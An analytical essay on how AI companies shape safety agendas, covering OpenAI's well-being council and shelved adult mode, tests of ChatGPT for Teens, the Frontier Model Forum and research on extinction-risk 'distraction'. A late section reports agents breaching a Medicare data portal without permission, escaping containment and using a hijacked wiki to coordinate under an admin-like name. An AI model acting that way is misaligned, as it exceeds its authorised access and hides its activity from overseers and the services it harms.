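OpenAI named the council's eight members on 14 October. Six were researchers or clinicians with university posts: David Bickham, who studies young people's use of social media; Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist who works on mental health; the psychologists Tracy Dennis-Tiwary and David Mohr; Sara Johansen, who founded a digital mental health clinic at Stanford; and Andrew Przybylski, who studies human behaviour and technology. The other two were Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist of everyone.AI, a non-profit concerned with children and AI, and Robert Ross, a former paediatrician who had run a large Californian health foundation.

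The council members' role, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), was to "advise us, pose questions" and help define healthy interactions with AI, so they could presumably raise subjects that OpenAI had not raised. But the company added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", which meant that the council could not stop a product. The announcement included no rules on pay, confidentiality or the publication of advice. OpenAI promised only to keep sharing what came out of the work.

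OpenAI set the agenda for the first meeting, held in person the week before the announcement. Members heard about the company's current work and met the teams they would advise. Some early discussions were about what well-being is and how ChatGPT might "empower" people.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* reported that the council's first meeting focused on the benefits of AI, but mainly criticized the absence of a suicide prevention expert. The gap was conspicuous because the best-known lawsuit against OpenAI was about a suicide. OpenAI also had a separate network of more than 250 physicians, and those working on ChatGPT's responses covered psychiatry and crisis intervention. The company may well have had the expertise it needed, but outsiders could not judge this because it named none of these clinicians when it introduced the council.

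The council had some early influence over details. Before the formal launch, OpenAI consulted individual members about which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. It said their feedback had shaped the tone of these alerts. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI said it was also working with council members on a "trusted contact" feature for adults.

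OpenAI's web page on the council now lists six members, without Johansen and Przybylski. Johansen went to work for OpenAI, and the company's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quotes her as its head of mental health and well-being product policy. The move put someone who had heard the council's concerns closer to the decisions. It also shows that a seat on the council can lead to a job at OpenAI, which might make some members more careful about criticising the company, though there is no sign that this prospect influenced Johansen.

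### Adult mode

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X, without warning his staff, that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The company planned to release the feature in December 2025. Altman wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". The council had held its first session only the week before, so it is unlikely to have discussed the plan in any depth.

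OpenAI missed the December date and moved the release to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed the council on what it now called "adult mode". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* account of the meeting. OpenAI had already told the members it intended to go ahead, and they unanimously objected. They argued that erotic conversations could foster an unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to gain access. The council had no suicide prevention specialist, but one member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

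The unanimity is informative because these advisers did not oppose emotional bonds with machines in general. Ars Technica had quoted De Choudhury as saying that a bond with a machine can be better than none for people without human connection. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports eight objectors, so she was apparently one of them.

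In early March OpenAI postponed the feature again, this time without setting a date. It said that it wanted to work on other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the delay, but it insisted that adult mode was still coming. The *Journal*'s account of the January meeting seems to have appeared after this postponement, so publicity about the council's objection probably did not cause the delay.

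Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The company confirmed this on 26 March, according to the AFP story *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

### Why OpenAI gave it up

The council was one of several sources of pressure, and OpenAI at first overrode it, working on the feature for about two months after all the members had objected. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers added such material to the training data during that time, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including incest, that were hard to filter out.

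The company's age prediction software, which guesses a user's age from behaviour, was another obstacle. At one point it classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. OpenAI had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have let in about 12 million of them. The Next Web gives a figure of about 10 per cent, but for users in general, which may be a different measurement.

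Some employees doubted that an erotic chatbot served OpenAI's mission, and *OpenAI Shelves Adult Mode Chatbot Amid Ethical Concerns, Strategic Turn* mentions staff resignations. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". OpenAI was also dropping other projects, and closed its video generator, Sora, in the same week. Sriram, summarising the *Financial Times* report for Reuters, mentions the focus on core products and the concerns of employees and investors, but not the council.

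The Next Web suggests that investors may have been decisive, which is a plausible guess because they were asking OpenAI to give up very little money. The best evidence for the council's influence is that OpenAI's stated reason for waiting, the need for research on emotional attachment, closely matches the members' first argument. But staff were making similar arguments, and OpenAI could have reached the same conclusion from the lawsuits alone. The council most likely strengthened a case for waiting that was already strong on other grounds, and it would probably have lost if the feature had been easy to build and popular with investors.

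The Decoder put the "sexy suicide coach" remark in a headline, an example of a vivid risk getting attention. The articles that repeated the phrase also reported the mundane failure behind it, the error rate in age prediction, which few people would otherwise have heard about.

### A panel on teenagers

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version of the chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. On 5 October the OpenAI Forum held a panel in Washington called "Responsible AI for Teens". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, moderated it and told the audience about the new product. Three of the four panellists had a formal connection with the company.

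| Speaker | Position | Tie to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Lehane (moderator) | Chief global affairs officer, OpenAI | Executive |
| Arthur C. Evans Jr. | Chief executive, American Psychological Association (APA) | APA's work with OpenAI on youth mental health, announced 6 August |
| Chuck Melley | Senior vice president, CodeAI | CodeAI's "signature partnership" with OpenAI, announced 18 August |
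| Mathilde Cerioli | Chief scientist, everyone.AI | Member of the well-being council |
| Kate Ruane | Director of the Free Expression Project, Center for Democracy & Technology | None apparent |

The APA, the main professional body for American psychologists, plans to help OpenAI write guidance for parents, clinicians and school psychologists. It will also advise on design. Evans said the aim was to get psychological knowledge to "the people building these systems". OpenAI and CodeAI, which teaches students about computing and AI, will set up another advisory council to help shape ChatGPT for Teens, according to OpenAI's *Partnering with CodeAI to prepare the first AI generation* (2026). Neither announcement mentions payment.

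The panellists were sensible people to ask, and working with OpenAI did not stop them from criticising it. *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (Langreo, 2026) reports that they suggested ways to give companies an incentive to develop responsible products, a somewhat uncomfortable subject for the host. But Lehane put most of his questions to people whose organisations were working with his. Nobody on the panel came from a family suing OpenAI or from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that was about to publish a large test of the product.

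### What came up in Paris

OpenAI has published transcripts of two similar sessions from 15 June 2026, when the Forum met in Paris alongside a G7 summit. In the first, *Youth Wellbeing in the Age of AI* (2026), Lisa Robinson of the OECD questioned Lehane, Cerioli and Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI. In the second, Lehane interviewed Bruce Reed, who leads Common Sense Media's work on AI safety. Both sessions predate ChatGPT for Teens, so they are only a rough guide to the October discussion.

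Cerioli was the most specific about harm. She said that surveys two years earlier had mostly asked about cheating on homework, whereas at least half of teenagers now sometimes used AI for companionship. She thought experts had expected this because they already understood adolescents and one-sided attachments. She read out a chatbot's reply to a teenager who had called it a best friend. The chatbot first explained that an AI system could not feel friendship as humans do, then told the teenager that it truly enjoyed their conversations and would always be there. She could not remember which company's model had written this, but said they all did much the same.

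Lehane listed five minimum safeguards: age estimation that defaults to a teenage version when in doubt, tools for parents, no targeted advertising to children, regular reminders that the chatbot is an AI, and a way to escalate dangerous conversations to families, experts or the police. He also promoted a proposal from OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) for an international institute on youth AI safety. He said that governments' existing AI safety institutes had concentrated on catastrophic risk and that children's safety was equally important. In this case, an AI executive used his company's forum to ask for more attention to a comparatively ordinary harm.

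Chappaz went further than Lehane. She wanted companies to evaluate their models before children used them and give scientists the data they needed, and she thought "a bit of regulation" was necessary. She also said no safeguard for children could work unless the company knew the children's ages. In between, the panel spent about eight of its 32 minutes on education and AI literacy, including Lehane's comparison of how Europe and China had treated the printed word since the fifteenth century.

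The second session, OpenAI's *A Conversation with Common Sense Media's Bruce Reed about Youth Safety* (2026), was even friendlier. Reed and Lehane have known each other since about 1992, when both were in Democratic politics, and the interview ended with Reed nicknaming Lehane "Napoleon". Reed nevertheless asked for controls that alert parents when something goes wrong, and for tests of AI products before they go on sale. He also said AI companies had no commercial need to make children dependent on their products, unlike tobacco companies, which had to "addict people when they're young".

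Neither transcript contains the word "suicide". Nobody mentioned the lawsuits or adult mode, even when Lehane and Cerioli, who had reportedly opposed adult mode, discussed age checks on stage. OpenAI had shelved the feature less than three months earlier. These omissions could have innocent explanations, since an OECD official chose the panel's questions, the occasion was diplomatic, and the council's advice may have been confidential. Perhaps more important, no one gave a figure for how often any safeguard worked. Lehane's only statistics were about use, for example that about 90 per cent of users aged 13 to 18 used ChatGPT for learning at some point in a week.

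Few members of the public watched these sessions. At one count, the two recordings had 415 and 255 views on the Forum's website, compared with 28,100 for a 2023 talk on mathematics. The autumn programme also included sessions on wildlife research, biodefence and the founders of Pixar. Any influence the Forum has on the children's safety agenda probably comes through the officials who attend and speak, rather than through the size of its audience.

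### The assessment of 7 October

Two days after the Washington panel, Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). The assessment rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18 and asks OpenAI to stop marketing it and keep teenagers off ChatGPT for now. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and settings that OpenAI turns on for accounts it believes belong to teenagers, not a separate model. The institute had happened to test ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, before the launch. Afterward, it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 prompts in all, to find out what the new version had changed.

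The subjects overlap heavily with those of the Paris sessions.

| Safeguard | Paris, June 2026 | Test results, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents | Lehane and Reed both recommended a way to alert families | No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts after explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating |
| Age estimation | Lehane said OpenAI used the teenage version if unsure | Accounts registered to adults never switched, even after testers said they were 13 |
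| Friend-like language | Cerioli read out an example | ChatGPT still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person |
| Learning | Discussed at length as an opportunity | Students could choose "Show me the answer" or leave parent-set study hours by deleting a tag |
| Help in a crisis | Passing references to distress | ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals that the institute thought necessary |

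The Forum did cover these safeguards. Its speakers discussed which ones companies ought to have, while the institute asked whether the ones OpenAI had already built worked. Announcing a safeguard looks like progress if the problem is that one is missing, but parents need test results if the problem is that an existing one is unreliable.

Some protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. But the institute found that others had got worse since the launch, and that ChatGPT fell below the institute's 95 per cent pass mark on three of the five most serious harms it tests for. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says OpenAI's publicity would lead parents to believe that the chatbot would tell them if their child was in trouble, would not act like a friend and would not simply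 do the homework. He said that on all three, it was not behaving very differently from the earlier version.

The failed alerts are directly relevant to the well-being council because members advised OpenAI in 2025 on how to notify parents. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI*, undated notes of a briefing for European internet safety centres, also records that the company's experts were looking at how to do this. OpenAI has said that they helped with the tone of the messages, but not that they tested whether parents received any.

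### OpenAI's response

OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work. According to *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, the company said that "the bulk of their testing" might have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate.

This objection carries some weight for the alerts. The institute says it checked that its accounts were in the new teenage mode, but the parental controls on them may still not have been ready. The testers did receive alerts from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, and they concluded that alerts depend on a long history rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI's explanation also fits this result, because an older account's controls have had more time to start working. Under either explanation,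 a parent might not be alerted to a suicidal message sent the day after linking an account.

The timing of parental controls cannot explain the other failures, because whether ChatGPT refers a suicidal teenager to a helpline or claims to be a friend does not depend on a parent's account. A better reason for caution is that the institute itself decided which conversations warranted a referral, and its staff posed as teenagers. OpenAI may also have changed ChatGPT in other ways since July, so it is hard to attribute every difference to the teenage mode.

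### Common Sense Media's own ties

Common Sense Media was not a complete outsider either, because OpenAI and other technology companies help to fund it, as the Associated Press noted. The institute discloses that its funders include makers of the products it tests, but says they have no control over its results.

The two organisations had been opponents until recently. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists fought a California bill on children and chatbots that Common Sense Media had co-sponsored, which the governor vetoed in October 2025. Each organisation then planned its own ballot measure. CalMatters (2026) found that OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. On 9 January 2026 they merged the measures into the Parents & Kids Safe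 AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the act included age checks, parental controls, a ban on advertising aimed at children and protection against emotional manipulation.

Other campaigners thought the merger involved too many concessions. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* relays a *San Francisco Standard* report that some members of the coalition promoting the act did not know OpenAI was paying for it.

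The October assessment asked OpenAI to keep every teenager off its chatbot, which suggests that the company's money did not soften the institute's judgment of the product. If the partnership had an effect, it is more likely to appear in the law that OpenAI and the institute proposed together, in which EPIC saw a concession on lawsuits, than in the test scores.

Outsiders had been asking for this kind of evidence since the launch. In *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026), specialists said OpenAI had to prove it could be trusted. The Youth AI Safety Institute had published its own questions the same month in *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, starting with how well the product supports learning. It also warned that parental controls do little for most families, who either do not understand them or never turn them on.

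The Washington panel did not keep the assessment's results out of the news. *Education Week* covered the panel, while the Associated Press, Engadget, Futurism and the *Los Angeles Times* covered the assessment. OpenAI still got some of its own material into that coverage. The *Los Angeles Times* story, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), also reported on the company's first study of how teenagers use its products.

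## The Frontier Model Forum and the dispute over catastrophic risk

At OpenAI's Paris session on teenagers, Chris Lehane said that governments' AI safety institutes had concentrated on catastrophic risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that his company, OpenAI, helped found, also concentrates on "frontier risk", meaning severe harm from the most capable AI models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. Since 2023 critics have argued that talk of such catastrophes draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Discussion of trolley problems and driverless cars drew a similar complaint, but AI companies have taken a much larger part in discussing catastrophic risk than car makers took in discussing trolley problems.

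### Members, money and remit

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023. They invited other developers to join and promised to promote safety research, standards and independent evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. To qualify, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale (Frontier Model Forum, *Membership*), which in practice excludes unions, charities and universities.

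Membership fees fund the Forum. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025, about a third of what the Partnership on AI received in 2024. Each member has one seat on the board, and outsiders have none. Four of the six directors have job titles in policy or public affairs.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the organisation focuses on significant risks to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyber threats. It defines a "frontier" model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so the label moves to newer models as the technology improves. The Forum has the same type of non-profit status as American trade associations, but it does not lobby. It has,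 however, sent US government bodies five sets of comments since 2024, and it testified before a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. It can therefore influence which risks officials think about without asking them to support a bill.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 24 issue briefs, technical reports and research updates up to July 2026. Their titles give a rough idea of what the Forum covers.

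| Subject, judging by title | Number |
|---|---|
| Biological risk | 5 |
| Cyberattacks and the security of AI systems | 5 |
| Nuclear security | 1 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks together | 1 |
| General methods, such as risk thresholds, testing and incident reporting | 12 |

None of the titles refers to discrimination, jobs, privacy, children or consumer protection. Some of the general methods could also apply to those subjects, since outside assessors can test a model for bias as well as for knowledge of viruses. The subject closest to the members' commercial interests is adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a better one without permission. Distillation is worth studying for safety reasons because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also takes business from the members.

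The Forum has more influence over research than its own budget suggests. In late 2023, its four founders and several philanthropic donors created the $12 million AI Safety Fund. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. One grant paid for a 322-question test of how well a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. The second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. It included synthetic content, the category that covers deepfakes, which was the closest the fund came to an everyday consumer harm.

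The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally managed the fund. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security research. The change put an industry body in charge of the fund, though the grants had covered much the same subjects under the institute.

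### The case for a narrow remit

The Forum has good reasons to leave out so much. Only a few companies can examine the newest models before release, and some of what they find is dangerous to publish. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Six competitors can probably share this information more safely than the Partnership on AI's 150 members could. The Partnership already works on labour and fairness, and the Forum, with $3 million a year, would struggle to do useful work on every harm from AI.

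The Forum has also given a safety reason for withholding some information from the public. In a brief on biological tests, it proposed that companies publish some results, share others only with trusted experts and keep the rest private, partly because of "attention hazards", the danger that publicity about a risk will encourage someone to exploit it. This is a sensible precaution with pathogens, but outsiders cannot check whether a company has withheld a result for safety or to avoid embarrassment.

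The Forum's narrow remit becomes a problem if officials start to treat the subjects it covers as all of AI safety. A company could then follow every recommended practice on biological weapons and still sell software that discriminates against some job applicants.

### The extinction statement

The dispute over distraction began shortly before the Forum existed. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did independent scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had left Google that month to warn about the dangers of AI. The company leaders' signatures gave the statement much of its news value, but it did not come from an industry-hosted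 forum.

Critics reacted quickly. In June the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and argued that such talk suited technology companies and hindered regulation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their editorial and disputes it. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the talk of doomsday a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said it diverted resources and legislators' attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also warned against distraction, although the committee did not rule out a catastrophe. The article also objects that rich countries worry about extinction while misinformation already does damage in places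 such as Kenya.

Some executives agreed with the critics. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said it was absurd for people to spend all their time debating extinction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate problems. Meta joined the Forum six months later. AI companies evidently disagreed about whether talk of extinction was good for them, which makes it hard to see such talk as an industry strategy.

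*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge into two steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and these distract people from present harms. Either step could fail. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and the rapid development that followed would also explain why more people began to fear extinction. Even if the talk did attract investment, the money would not necessarily make anyone less concerned about bias. The paper identifies a greater concern in the conduct of technology executives. Those who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms, though they can do this without mentioning extinction.

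### What headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The rest saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in tone.

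Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Headlines about existential risk led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If those headlines also distracted people from immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ratings of those risks should have fallen.

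| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

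The last column is roughly the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the critics predicted. Its probability is just above 0.05, and the change did not recur in the larger third study. The only change with a probability clearly below 0.05 is in the opposite direction. In the first study, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm as well. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

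This is good evidence that a frightening article doesn't make its readers forget about bias, but weaker evidence about attention over time. The participants read a few headlines and answered questions right afterwards, whereas Stone and McCombs found that a topic takes months to rise on the public agenda. A rating scale also lets people give every risk the highest score. The experiments did include ranking tasks, which force people to choose between risks, but Hoes and Gilardi based their published conclusion on the ratings.

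A survey also cannot show how editors fill a front page or how a legislature uses its committee time. Space and time are limited, and the people allocating them respond to deadlines, sources and lobbyists as well as to their own worries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Hoes herself qualified the finding, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing people's alertness to present problems.

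Extinction is a vivid threat, but it may be too remote from most people's lives to hold their attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They say concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work mainly for campaign and policy organisations, so they have a practical interest in which messages work.

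### Searches, grants and news

Google search data from 2023 show no general decline in attention to present harms. After the burst of publicity about extinction that spring, searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation (a measure of how much search interest normally varies) higher than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the publicity. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half as much, while searches about autonomous weapons fell. In a simple statistical model that controls for general interest in AI, searches about copyright tended to be somewhat lower when searches about existential risk were higher, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League tended to be higher. The model cannot control for everything else in the news, and a rise in searches does not rule out the possibility that publicity about extinction displaced some attention to present harms.

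Funding did not obviously shift away from AI's present harms either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the statement.

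Later counts of news stories point in the same direction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find articles describing negative effects of AI and sort those effects by type of risk. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common type overall. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use, and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental risks. The sample leaves out paywalled articles, which may be a serious gap for a study of newspapers. But in a wider sample from 27 countries, existential risks came fifth out of six categories, behind societal, legal, content safety and cognitive risks. If there were relatively few stories about extinction, they could not have displaced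 much other coverage.

*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) likewise found that three leading American daily newspapers emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. Their tone was more positive when developers or sellers were the only people discussing their own tools, which suggests a more ordinary kind of industry influence. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reported that nearly 60 per cent of British news articles about AI in 2018 were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities.

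North American news organisations are more cautious about AI than those elsewhere, but most of the difference can be explained without companies' warnings, because North American news is more negative in general. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that 33 per cent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent elsewhere. Among North American articles mainly about other subjects, 41 per cent were negative. When they adjusted for this general negativity, the regional gap in cautionary stories fell from 15 percentage points to five. They did not separate warnings about catastrophe from warnings about bias or greed, so their study cannot show which kind is growing.

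The clearest sign that AI risks compete for attention is the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables about risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, taking time that other subjects could have had, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. But the government had planned the event around severe risks, and said that existing international and national processes were better suited to harms such as bias and misinformation. The summit might not have happened without the fear of catastrophe. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as severe risks, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".

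### How companies influence policy

Researchers who study lobbying have found considerable industry influence on the policy agenda, though little of it depends on claims about catastrophic risk. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews that one researcher conducted in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. In 15 of them, the experts named agenda-setting as an important way for industry to influence American AI policy. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine.

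The experts said companies held workshops and presentations for policymakers, a method very close to an industry-hosted forum, and that these events helped define which harms mattered. One AI ethics researcher complained that a focus on generating text and images drew attention away from police, military and surveillance uses. Others said that companies steered talks towards technical details, where they had the advantage over civil society groups, or that they warned regulation would help China win an "AI arms race".

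Companies can also set the agenda by writing the first draft of the rules. Interviewees mentioned Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of its own models as an example of a voluntary standard that regulators might adopt. Such policies are a main subject of the Frontier Model Forum's work, and the Forum says it helped pioneer them. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that three of the Forum's founders, which had earlier wanted federal oversight, intend to create their own standards body, modelled on the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. If the new body keeps to frontier risk, that focus could affect which harms have rules at all, as well as what voluntary briefs cover.

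The interviews are better evidence of how influence works than of how much there is. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees partly through their own contacts and approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They also showed interviewees a list of possible mechanisms, including agenda-setting, before asking which ones mattered, and people are more likely to mention something they have just read. Most of the interviewees did not believe that American AI policy had already been captured.

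Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, worked from news reports instead. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, event sponsorship and ethics washing, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. Most of the articles appeared around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments that served to justify capture, which they grouped into 11 types. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). None of the 11 is about catastrophe, even though the British summit was largely about severe risks.

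This counts against the idea that companies mainly use warnings about extinction to avoid regulation. Appeals to growth and national interest were apparently more useful for dissuading officials from making rules on bias or copyright. But news reports probably miss many of the private workshops that Wei's interviewees described.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledged other limits. They did not try to measure how common capture is or whether any mechanism changed a law. Two people read each of the 100 articles. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 from Reuters. The total of 249 is therefore weak evidence of how often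 capture happens.

### When a frontier risk became a present harm

Incidents in 2026 made it harder to distinguish speculative catastrophes from harms that had already happened, which critics could do fairly clearly in 2023. In June, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

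Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, described three major incidents in which agents escaped the environments meant to contain them. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. They made some edits under a name almost identical to an administrator's. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before disclosing it. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it personifies software and obscures more important issues.

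The Medicare breach involved both kinds of risk in the dispute. An AI system broke into a computer network without permission, which is a small version of what the Forum was founded to prevent. The breach was also a security failure at a public health service, followed by a long delay in telling the people responsible for the service. That delay was an ordinary management failure, much like Cruise's incomplete account of its accident in San Francisco. A regulator would have been poorly prepared for the breach if it had dismissed frontier risk as speculative or studied only extinction.

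The incidents strengthen the case for the Forum's choice of subjects. The Forum published a brief on sharing information about, reporting and responding to incidents on 12 May, and one on the security of AI agents on 3 June, months before the Australian government learned of the problem. But the briefs are advice to the Forum's members, and OpenAI, one of its founders, still left Australia uninformed for about three months.

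## Designs for setting the agenda independently of industry

The companies that pay for the Frontier Model Forum also hold every seat on its board, so they control which subjects it takes up. Other bodies withhold at least one of these powers from the firms whose products they examine. Some give sponsors no say over a study's results, though sponsors may still influence which studies happen. Others let a panel choose its own questions, but the panel may be unable to get the data to answer them.

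### The Health Effects Institute

In 1977 the US Clean Air Act began requiring car makers to test the health effects of their exhaust. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency were on poor terms, and their competing studies did little to advance understanding, according to Greenbaum's *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022). In 1980 the two sides created the Health Effects Institute, which Greenbaum later led, to produce research that both could trust. By 1986 the agency was sharing the cost with 24 makers of cars and engines, according to the congressional auditors' report *Air Quality Standards* (GAO, 1986).

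The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on the institute's board of directors. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee selects proposals competitively. A separate Review Committee examines the finished work and writes a commentary, which the institute publishes with the study, whatever the results are. The second committee is useful because people who chose a study have a reason to think well of it. The institute takes no position on policy, so it has no earlier recommendation to defend when new results come in.

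Sponsors can still influence the agenda through the institute's five-year research plan, which responds to their needs and those of other interested parties. Greenbaum says sponsors give input on priorities but take no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. The tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research had a scientific board too, but its executives could also award grants themselves.

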